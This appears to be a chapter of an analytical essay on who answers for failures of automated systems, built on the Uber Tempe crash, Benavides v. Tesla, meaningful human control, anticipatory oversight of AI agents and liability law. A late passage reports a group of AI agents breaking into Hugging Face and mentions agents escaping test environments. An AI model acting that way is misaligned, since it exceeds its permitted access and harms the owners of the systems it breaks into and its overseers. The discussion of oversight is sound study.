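| Use one operator instead of two | Uber's self-driving division | More cars on the road, and a simpler way to take notes |
| Rarely review the videos | Uber's local managers | They usually checked only after someone reported a violation |
| Allow tests without an application | Arizona's governor | The state had almost no rules for test cars with someone inside |
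| Look away from the road | Vasquez | Company policy forbade using a phone |

Each of Uber's choices removed a safeguard and left more for the operator to do, though some were defensible individually. A car that brakes hard for shadows may cause a crash behind it, and two braking systems that issue conflicting commands are also dangerous. But holding back automatic braking is reasonable only if somebody is ready to brake instead, and Uber had just removed the second operator from the car and rarely checked on the one who remained.

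An ambulance service would make the same mistake if it chose setting B because call handlers would catch the extra misses, then cut the number of handlers because the software was so good. The software would then miss more cases, and fewer handlers would be there to catch them.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because of her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their inattention, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

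### Who was prosecuted

Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber, so they passed the charging decision to Sheila Polk, the county attorney of Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She didn't explain why. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

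Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone, and said the crash was "not a question of if but when". Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme.

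Vasquez's account of where she was looking changed. She told NTSB investigators she had been using the tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She pleaded guilty, so this version was never tested at trial. If it is true, it raises the question of whether Uber's staff expected operators to read messages while a car was moving.

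Uber did have to explain itself to the NTSB, which obtained its data, interviewed its staff and recommended changes. The NTSB received the fullest explanation, but it doesn't assign blame and can't punish anyone, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages. The prosecutors could have sought a punishment, but Polk's letter gave the public no reasons for clearing the company.

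### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology, and this may happen without anyone planning it.

Elish takes one example from the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level in an important tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The operators did make a mistake, but the plant's designers and managers had made it much more likely.

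Elish wrote about Tempe before the NTSB's final report and the guilty plea, and expected Vasquez to become such a figure. Within days of the crash, the city's police chief told a newspaper that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Elish thinks that moral crumple zones tend to form right after a publicised accident, when reporters know little except who was there. She contrasts this with the Therac-25, a machine that gave patients massive overdoses of radiation in the 1980s. The public heard about the overdoses only after months of inquiries had pointed to the software, and the newspapers blamed the computer. These few cases show how an operator can come to be blamed, but not how often that happens.

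Critics can object that Vasquez was inattentive. She had three weeks of training, knew that phones were forbidden and had enough time to save Herzberg's life. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. That is a little generous, because her show was already streaming before the car reached a public road, and boredom on that drive can't have made her start it. But she had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, which may well have convinced her that little would happen.

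The objection refutes any claim that she was innocent, because she only had to look up, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island needed better instruments. But it doesn't show that the right people bore the consequences. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's infrequent checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Its managers therefore knew that some operators looked away, yet the car they had designed depended on nobody doing so at the wrong moment. If a more conscientious person had been driving that night, Herzberg would probably have lived, but somebody else might have died when the next operator looked away.

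Vasquez's conviction is therefore only partly an example of a moral crumple zone. She deserved blame for her own conduct, but prosecuting only her also drew attention away from decisions she had no control over.

### Can people catch a machine's mistakes?

The NTSB reviewed studies of industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation, and concluded that people are "very poor" at watching automation for failures. They are worse at it when failures are rare. A developer who makes a system more reliable may therefore make the people monitoring it less likely to notice when it fails.

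At setting A, the ambulance software leaves 90,040 calls a year unmarked, and 40 of these, or about one in 2,250, are life-threatening. A handler who reviewed 30 unmarked calls per shift would come across a miss about once every 75 shifts. For months, agreeing with the software would almost always be right. The calls it misses are also likely to be the vague ones that people find difficult, so the service can't assume that a handler's mistakes are independent of the software's.

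Human oversight has had mixed results in medicine. The doctors who could correct the American risk score for complex illness barely changed which patients joined the programme. But in the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists supported by AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it. Radiologists may do better because they still have images to examine, while the person behind the wheel of a self-driving car has almost nothing to do until something goes wrong. Two cases can't establish this, but it is consistent with research Elish cites on pilots, whose awareness tends to drop and whose skills fade as automation takes over more of the flying.

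Companies can improve human oversight. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Google's self-driving project instead changed its focus after deciding that it couldn't reasonably solve how to hand control back to a person in difficult situations.

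An organisation can also measure how well its overseers perform. The ambulance service could mix recordings of real emergencies, labelled as low priority, into its handlers' practice sessions and count how many they catch. If they caught 10 out of 100, the service could not justify assuming in its safety case that they catch half. The test would probably overstate the handlers' usual performance, because they would know they were practising.

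### Meaningful human control

A person can sit at the wheel without being in control, which raises the question of what control requires. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a theoretical basis, building on an account of responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that account, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they can call their own.

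Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain as follows:

- Tracking: the system's behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If a reason were different, the behaviour would be different too.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

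Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system constantly, so a car with nobody inside could meet both. Having someone in the driver's seat does not guarantee that either is met.

Uber's car did not respond to the most important reason for stopping, that a person was about to be in its way. That reason was just as strong wherever Herzberg crossed, but the software was designed as if people crossed only at crosswalks. The car did respond to Uber's reason for avoiding unnecessary hard braking, so an engineer who asked only whether the system responded to human reasons could have answered yes. That test is useful only once somebody has decided whose reasons count, and these should include pedestrians' reasons as well as those of the company testing the car.

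Tracing is harder to judge. Vasquez knew how to operate the system, but she had no say in its braking rules or in how many people were in the car. The engineers understood the braking rules, but the head of operations, who was responsible for safety, had no background in safety. The NTSB's account does not identify anyone who both understood how all the safeguards depended on each other and had accepted responsibility for the combination. Without such a person, everyone could do their own job and assume that someone else had checked how the safeguards worked together.

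The same tests apply to the ambulance system. Suppose two callers describe identical chest pain, one in their native language and one in a second language, and the software marks only the native speaker's call urgent. Tracking fails because an accent has changed the outcome, although the reason to send an ambulance is the same. Tracking also fails if the service decides that misses are worse than it used to think, but nobody changes the threshold. Tracing fails if the manager who chose setting B never read the manual. This failure is the easiest to correct, since the manager can learn what the setting does and either accept responsibility for it or change it.

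Critics complain that meaningful human control is vague. Liu and Xu report that it has no universally accepted definition and isn't yet part of international humanitarian law, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective. The two conditions help, but they don't specify how closely a system must track a reason or how much a person must understand. Perhaps nobody fully understands a large learned model, but for reliability decisions it seems enough for somebody to know how often the system fails, how it fails, for whom it fails, and what happens after a failure.

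### Overseeing an agent in advance

Human monitoring is even less practical when an AI agent takes hundreds of small actions. The agent saves hardly any work if a person has to approve each one, but a person who reviews only the totals may not notice harm until after it has happened.

Baum and colleagues imagine a research-group leader whose agent answers her email and schedules her meetings. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines. But over a week, most of the declined meetings turn out to be with students, who tend to ask at short notice. She cares about supervising students and would never have chosen this pattern, but she could not have seen it from any single refusal.

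Baum and colleagues use Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci's distinction between proximal and distal reasons. Proximal reasons bear on an immediate action, such as declining a meeting because the time is taken. Distal reasons are broader plans, values and commitments, such as being a good supervisor. An agent can respond perfectly to proximal reasons and still ignore distal ones. Baum and colleagues therefore propose "anticipatory oversight", in which the person in charge writes down the distal reasons before the agent starts work, in a form that the agent can follow and others can inspect. This document, the "normative agenda", has four kinds of content. An ambulance service could write one for an agent that moves idle crews around the region.

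| Content of the agenda | In the ambulance service |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Reach life-threatening emergencies quickly throughout the region |
| Limits on what the agent may do | Never leave a district without a crew |
| Considerations for cases the rules don't settle | Villages shouldn't always wait longer so that the city's average improves |
| Triggers for calling a person | Two major accidents at once, or a week of rising delays in any district |

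The person in charge then inspects what the agent did, looks for patterns that nobody intended, and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues present this as an addition to real-time oversight, because the triggers determine when a human has to step in. They also apply answerability without fault to the person who sets the agenda, who had the opportunity to take precautions.

Control seems to lie more in setting a system's agenda than in being ready to take the wheel. The decisions that mattered most in Tempe were already part of the system when Vasquez started her shift. Uber had in effect set the agenda, but it left out a hazard that its own trainers knew about, and it didn't use its videos to check whether the human backup was working.

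The proposal is philosophical and doesn't show that agents will follow such an agenda. The paper accepts that an agenda without a mechanism to make the agent respond to it is only a statement of intent. A service could test this by changing one instruction at a time and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as it should. Even then, a written agenda might reassure managers more than it should. A manager who writes "treat all districts fairly" but never looks at the waiting times has no more control than one who watches a screen without paying attention.

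### Who should be able to stop a system

Giving humans the final decision can make an accident worse, as it did at Three Mile Island, where operators shut off pumps that would have helped to cool the reactor. They had the authority and the means to override the system but didn't know enough to do it well.

Poor human control can also kill people after automation disconnects. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected because it had lost the readings it needed, and the pilots had to fly without some of the usual computer protections. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled, so its wings no longer produced enough lift. Lowering the nose would have ended the stall. Another pilot tried to, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. All 228 people on board died. Elish points out that the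 pilots had become the fallback for a system that had given them little practice at flying by hand. She also notes that automation has made air travel much safer overall, so handing everything back to pilots isn't the remedy.

The ambulance service can estimate the effect of an override before allowing it. Suppose that, at setting A, handlers may downgrade calls the software has marked urgent, and they correctly downgrade half of the 8,000 false alarms but also 3% of the 1,960 real emergencies. Missed emergencies would rise from 40 to about 99, and 4,000 false alarms would remain. Setting B, with no downgrading, would miss about as many emergencies (100) but produce only 3,000 false alarms, so changing the threshold would work better than adding the human check.

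Now suppose that handlers are only allowed to upgrade calls. They upgrade 1,000, which prevents 10 of the 40 misses but adds 990 false alarms. That is 99 false alarms for each miss prevented, so the upgrades are worthwhile if a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Deciding which overrides to allow is therefore another decision about which errors to prefer. A service that mainly wants to avoid misses should make it easier for handlers to send an ambulance than to withhold one.

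Stopping the whole system raises a different problem. A test car can usually pull over, and a few days without testing endangers nobody. If the ambulance service switches off setting A, its handlers will miss emergencies at a rate of 100 a year instead of 40, or a little over one extra miss a week. But if the software has the hidden fault imagined earlier, which causes 250 misses a year, leaving it on costs nearly three extra misses a week. If p is the probability of such a fault, a pause prevents more misses than it causes when

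150p > 60(1 − p),

which means when p is above about 29%. One odd ranking wouldn't justify a pause, but a cluster of missed strokes on the morning after an update probably would.

A handler is likely to notice such a cluster first, and a manager who has promised savings from the software may be slow to believe it. It therefore makes sense to let any handler demand an immediate decision from an on-duty senior clinician who has the power to switch the software off and no stake in its success. Whoever restarts it should have to explain in writing what has changed. After the Tempe crash, Uber introduced a system that lets any employee report a safety concern and ask for testing to stop.

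People also have to be able to override the system without being penalized for it. The NTSB mentions a criticism of California's rule on reporting disengagements, which is that a company that wants a low count can set its cars to stay in autonomous mode longer in risky situations. An ambulance service that ranked its handlers by how rarely they overrode the software would create the same incentive to leave the software in control.

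An outside authority should also be able to stop a system, because everyone inside the organisation may want it to continue. Arizona's governor ordered a halt to Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg's death, although Uber had already stopped them. The state could have asked beforehand how the company would keep its operators attentive. Pennsylvania later began reviewing companies' plans. For tests on roads with speed limits above 25 mph, it asked for either a second operator or extra training. Its permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied, and officials asked each for more information before approving its tests.

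## Who answers in law

Officials who review a company's test plans can act before anyone is hurt. After an accident, injured people and bereaved families usually have to sue, and whether they win depends on which rule the court applies. In a negligence case, the court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. In a product liability case, it decides whether the product was defective, no matter how careful the manufacturer was. Under strict liability for dangerous activities, the defendant pays for the harm even if it took every precaution.

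If a caller dies after the system misses the emergency at setting A, nobody would have to pay under negligence law, because the ambulance service chose the setting with care. Under product liability, the family would have to show that the software was defective, and missing one emergency in fifty may not count as a defect. Only strict liability would guarantee the family compensation.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

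In 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man who should have been looking after it was ashore. When the case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, reached Judge Learned Hand in 1947, he wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of that harm (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < PL.

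If a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, PL is the expected harm the precaution would prevent. On the earlier figures, the ambulance service would prevent 60 misses and six deaths a year by using setting A instead of setting B. Preventing those deaths is worth $85.2 million at the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death. The burden is $2 million for extra trips, plus any deaths those trips cause by tying up crews.

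| Deaths caused by false alarms | Burden of setting A | Harm it prevents | Is choosing setting B negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $85.2 million | Yes |
| One per 1,000 | $73 million | $85.2 million | Yes, by a modest margin |
| One per 800 | $90.8 million | $85.2 million | No |

The family has to prove negligence. A service that never studied how often its false alarms lead to deaths might therefore benefit from its ignorance, unless the court finds that failing to study this was itself negligent.

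The family can choose which missing precaution to complain about, so a good lawyer might attack the lack of nurse callbacks instead of the threshold. For $30 a call, or about $152,000 a year, the service could keep setting B and have a nurse immediately phone back the callers in the 5,060 calls on which settings A and B differ. Suppose the nurses catch half of the 60 emergencies, which prevents three deaths valued at $42.6 million in total, and also send ambulances to 500 false alarms. Even if every 800 false alarms cause one death, the total burden is only about $9.2 million. A manager could therefore justify choosing setting B and still lose the case for not adding callbacks.

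Judges seldom ask juries to do such calculations, and usually ask them what a reasonable person would have done. The formula, like cost-benefit analysis, also doesn't account for how a risk is shared.

### The case for strict liability

When a company takes reasonable care, the victims bear the harm that remains. At setting A, about four callers a year would still die after a miss, and their families would get nothing. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

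Supporters of strict liability think that whoever profits from a system should pay for the harm it does. They also argue that in a negligence case, a victim's family has to identify a precaution the company should have taken, although the company knows far more about its model. A company that has to pay for every death has a reason to look for such precautions itself, and to ask whether it should be running the system at all.

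In Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), Deven Desai, a professor of business law, argues that AI programs probably count as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite. He relies on *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. The judges held that anyone who keeps something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must pay for the damage if it does. The rule fits an AI agent that breaks out of its developer's isolated test environment, but it fits ambulance software poorly, because nothing escapes and the harm comes from a failure to send help. Desai also notes that the rule doesn't cover activities in common usage, which may exclude most everyday AI products.

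The main objection to strict liability is that it can deter companies from offering systems that save lives. Setting A reduces the deaths from missed calls from ten a year to four. If the vendor had to pay $14.2 million for each of those four, it would owe $56.8 million a year for a product that prevents six deaths. Because the vendor earns nothing beyond its fee for the lives saved, it would withdraw unless the ambulance service raised the fee enough to cover the damages. If it withdrew, ten people a year would die again, with nobody liable for most of them.

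In the 1980s, several American manufacturers stopped making the whooping cough vaccine after a wave of lawsuits. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. A similar fund for ambulance software could compensate families while keeping the software in use, but a flat tax would give careless vendors no extra reason to improve, because they would pay the same rate as careful ones.

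Liability is also meant to deter. The security expert Bruce Schneier welcomes this in *AI and Liability* (2026), after a German court ruled in June 2026 that Google is liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users could check the answers. Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of summaries contained mistakes, which he calculates as 16,000 wrong summaries a second, though his figure assumes that every search produces a summary. If Google has to make false accusations against real people extremely rare before it can afford to offer the feature, he thinks users will be better off. His argument is persuasive for search summaries, because people can still read the original pages if the feature is withdrawn, but a patient whose ambulance service loses its software has no such alternative.

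### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that he was on the phone trying to book a flight when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was severely injured.

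The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the largely undisputed facts. The cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee overrode it by pressing the accelerator. About 66 seconds before the crash, a dashboard message warned that the cruise control wouldn't brake. The car kept steering. It detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, with only a visual alert.

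In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had shut off 23 times because he ignored warnings to pay attention. One of these "strikeouts" happened on the same drive as the crash. He could restore Autopilot by shifting into park and back into drive, and he often did. Tesla recorded the strikeouts but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. Tesla's manual described the steering feature as intended only for highways and limited-access roads, but he was able to use it on an unlit two-lane country road.

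Tesla blamed McGee, telling NPR that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and noting that he was speeding and overriding the system (Michigan Public, *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial*, 2025). Much of the evidence supported the company. McGee accepted that it was his job to watch for stop signs, and the families' experts conceded that he might have crashed even without Autopilot. But he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

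The families' lawyers said they had been willing to settle for $60 million, but Tesla refused, according to Fortune (2025). Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* reports that in August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owes about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, to punish and deter, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had settled with the families separately.

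After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged only the person in the driver's seat, but in a Tesla Autopilot case, a civil jury could divide responsibility between a careless driver and the company that designed the system. The victims in that case were bystanders, which mattered to the outcome. According to the Marquette post on the verdict, most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the Tesla drivers, and in most states a driver who is 67% at fault collects nothing. The same design flaw can therefore leave a manufacturer owing large damages or none, depending on whether the person harmed is a bystander or the driver.

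### Was the car defective?

Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. The second test applies reasoning much like the Hand formula's to a design.

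The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla on appeal, says the families' case rested on three missing features. Each corresponds to a kind of reliability decision.

| Missing feature | Decision that Tesla took | Main objection in the brief |
|---|---|---|
| A block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads | Where the system may operate | Not industry custom in 2019 |
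| A camera that checks whether the driver is watching | How to make sure the human fallback works | Not industry custom in 2019 |
| Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane | How to balance misses and false alarms | Braking for phantom hazards could cause crashes from behind |

The objection about braking is the strongest. It resembles Uber's reason for delaying emergency braking, and one of the families' experts never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have engaged.

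The appeal to industry custom is weaker. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, even though most of the industry didn't carry them. He reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. Florida law does require courts to judge a product by the knowledge that existed when the company made it, but engineers may know how to do something long before it becomes customary. McGee's car already limited its cruising speed on roads other than highways, so its software could evidently tell highways from other roads.

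The Chamber also objects that the verdict acts as an "innovation tax". The families claimed only that cars with Autopilot need these features, so Tesla could have avoided liability by offering no driver assistance. This is a fair worry if such systems save lives overall. But the families argued that Autopilot had made McGee complacent. If it did, it added a danger that ordinary cars don't have, and Tesla had good reason to guard against it.

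The Chamber's brief does not discuss the strikeouts, which are the most damaging part of the case against Tesla. One of the families' experts thought that a longer wait after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculative, and nobody can be sure what McGee would have done without Autopilot that evening. Still, a longer wait seems a very small burden as a precaution, because attentive drivers would rarely trigger it and Tesla already had a record of the drivers who did.

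### The appeal

Tesla (2025) asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that the car wasn't defective, that McGee alone caused the crash and that the company had given extensive warnings. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

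In July 2026, the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. Failing that, they want it to cancel or at least reduce the punitive damages, because they think excessive awards deter useful innovation.

How much Tesla owes depends on how the court reads Florida's cap, which limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. Judge Bloom based the cap on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which put it at about $387 million, well above the punitive award. Tesla's supporters count only the company's own share, $42.57 million, which would lower the cap to $127.71 million and the total to about $170 million.

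To illustrate the problem, the Chamber gives the example of a company that is 1% responsible for $1 million of harm. It would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. One counterargument is that punitive damages concern how badly the company behaved, and a manufacturer that recklessly ignores a danger is no less reckless because the driver was also careless.

Whether Tesla deserved any punishment is also in dispute. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Florida requires a disregard for life "equivalent to manslaughter" for punitive damages. *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* (Capriel, 2025) reports that a state appeals court rejected punitive claims over another 2019 crash, which killed the driver of a Model 3. The court found that his widow hadn't shown that Tesla probably knew its system would cause death or serious injury.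 The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the Eleventh Circuit appeal as pending.

### Three ways of allocating duties

Lawmakers can also settle in advance who has to do what. The EU's AI Act places most duties on the developer, which it calls the provider. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending ambulances, so it would cover the ambulance software. The provider must look for risks, reduce them, and make sure that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk and doesn't specify who judges it. In practice the provider does, and for emergency-call systems it also checks its own compliance.

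The provider must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. But the Act sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch mistakes, so an ambulance service might formally comply even if its handlers miss almost all of them.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency calls, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready.

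Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting those standards. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so the people who write the standards have great influence over what counts as safe enough. Supporters say that engineers know what they can measure and can update a standard faster than a parliament can amend a law. Critics object that companies can pay staff to sit on drafting committees for years, while patients' groups rarely can, and that nobody elected the committees to decide how many missed emergencies are tolerable.

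Leaving numbers out of the standards wouldn't answer the critics, because the vendor of the ambulance software would then choose the acceptable level of risk and only have to document it. The standards committee makes that choice if it specifies a limit, such as a 2% miss rate. The EU's legislators could have set the limit themselves, but they have not done so for emergency calls.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive governs claims for harm caused by defective products, including AI and other software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court would therefore have to decide whether callers are entitled to expect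 fewer than 40 misses a year.

The directive will help victims most by making their claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. A company remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce. It can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may remove that defence, which could allow families to recover compensation even for some failures that nobody could have foreseen.

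Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves duties from the driver to a company. Before a car can legally drive itself, a company must obtain authorisation and take responsibility for how the car drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for its driving, though they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. Companies that hide or falsify safety information commit a crime, and their senior managers can also be criminally liable. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

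McGee would still have been the driver under this law, because a car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely without anybody watching the road. The Act addresses his confusion by making it an offence to market a car in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. A difficulty remains when an authorised car signals its user to take over. The user becomes responsible again after a transition period, so whoever sets its length also decides how much risk passes from the company to a person who may have been reading.

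### Who answers for medical agents

American hospitals and AI companies are in a "standoff" over who will control autonomous agents and be responsible for them, according to Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI (quoted in Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He says that in most states the health care provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. Hospitals worry about high-risk uses in which clinicians may not know why an agent acted, and about agents that leave the hospital's protected systems and expose patients' records.

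Holding the healthcare provider liable makes sense when a doctor reads an AI system's suggestion and decides what to do, but it makes less sense when an agent acts alone, running on a model the hospital can't inspect. The hospital could then become an institutional moral crumple zone, paying for failures that only the developer could have prevented. But making the developer pay for everything would be equally hard to defend, because it doesn't choose which patients the agent treats or how many nurses are on duty.

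The American Medical Association proposes that responsibility go to whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. This would relieve the physicians it represents of some liability, but the principle is sound, and it works well when one party is clearly responsible for each decision. In the ambulance example, the vendor would answer for the software's trouble with accents and the service for its choice of threshold. The principle works less well when neither decision alone would have caused a death. If the vendor knew the software handled accents poorly and the service knew its threshold was high, but neither told the other, each could have prevented the harm, and a court would have to divide liability between them.

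In Utah, the company Doctronic is trying out AI-assisted prescription renewals and has bought malpractice insurance. Anderson says the state is considering shared liability, and he sees the insurance as a possible sign that technology companies will accept some responsibility. The insurance makes it more likely that patients harmed by a renewal will be compensated. It could also improve safety, because an insurer that has to pay for mistakes will want to know how often the system makes them before setting a premium. But if the premium doesn't depend on that rate, the insurance will protect the company without giving it a reason to make fewer mistakes.

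### What liability leaves unanswered

The law usually requires a victim to show that the defendant more probably than not caused the harm. At setting B, the software misses 40 emergencies a year among second-language callers, and the handlers alone would have missed 20. If those 20 are among the software's 40, the software caused the other 20 misses, but each family can show only a 50% chance that its relative's was one of them. That is just short of the standard, so all 40 families could lose. Some courts compensate people for a lost chance, which would give each family half of its damages. The total paid would then be right, but half the money would go to families whose relatives the handlers would have missed anyway.

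Chains of AI agents make causes even harder to trace. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard, who worry that an agent could divide a task among thousands of others until nobody can reconstruct what happened. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held to account for them, using categories from medieval English law on animals. A city's chatbot is like a small pet dog, whose owner pays for the occasional bite. Software that ranks emergency patients is more like a dangerous dog, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. Low-risk models that are freely copied are like foxes, which people mostly tolerate, and dangerous agents without an owner are like wolves.

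The comparison separates how dangerous a system is from whether anyone owns it. Making owners pay works for either kind of dog, but a wolf has no owner, so the authorities have to prevent systems like it from arising. Farrar's example of a system close to a wolf is the group of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Those agents surprised their developers, but they had an owner, and in November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

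A company that can predict its damages may also treat them as a business cost, especially when few victims recover anything. If one victim in five wins full compensation, the company pays for only a fifth of the harm and may save money by skipping precautions that would be worthwhile for society. Economists suggest multiplying damages to make up for the cases that go unpaid. Tesla's total bill is about 5.7 times its share of the compensation, which would be the right multiple if about 18% of comparable harm led to payment. Nobody seems to have measured the real percentage. The Chamber cites the $105 million cap on federal fines on carmakers for a related series of safety violations to argue that $200 million is excessive, but the cap may be too low to worry a large manufacturer.

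Paying for all the harm it causes does not give a company permission to cause it. The council may still refuse to let the ambulance vendor put second-language callers in twice as much danger, even if the vendor is willing to pay $14.2 million for each death.

A settlement can also prevent families from finding out what happened. The family of a man named Huang, whose Tesla hit a highway barrier while he was playing a game on his phone, settled just before trial for an undisclosed sum. If Tesla had agreed to pay $60 million in the Benavides case, the jury would never have considered the 23 strikeouts. Even though that case went to trial, the families struggled to get the facts. Electrek reports that Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the families' lawyers did not exist.

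Under the AI Act, someone whose health or rights suffer because of a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain what part the system played and the main reasons for the decision. But this right belongs to the person affected, who in the worst cases is dead. Benavides's family has a verdict that Tesla was 33% responsible, but they can't learn from it who at Tesla decided that a driver with 23 strikeouts could turn Autopilot back on by shifting into park, or why.

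## Norms for reliability decisions

A jury can't recover the reason for a decision if nobody wrote it down. Norms can require a named person to justify a decision in writing beforehand, and they can cover careless decisions that break no law. If, before selling the car, Tesla had needed a named person to justify letting drivers restore Autopilot after a strikeout by shifting into park, Benavides's family would know whom to ask. Each of the six norms below already has a counterpart in some institution, usually one older than AI.

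1. Whoever has authority over a reliability decision answers for it, and nobody answers for what they could not control.
2. Every such decision has a named owner and a written reason before use.
3. The organisation publishes its failure targets and its balance of errors.
4. Someone independent checks them.
5. Affected people can get an explanation, an appeal and a remedy.
6. Organisations report, study and repair failures.

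### Authority and answerability

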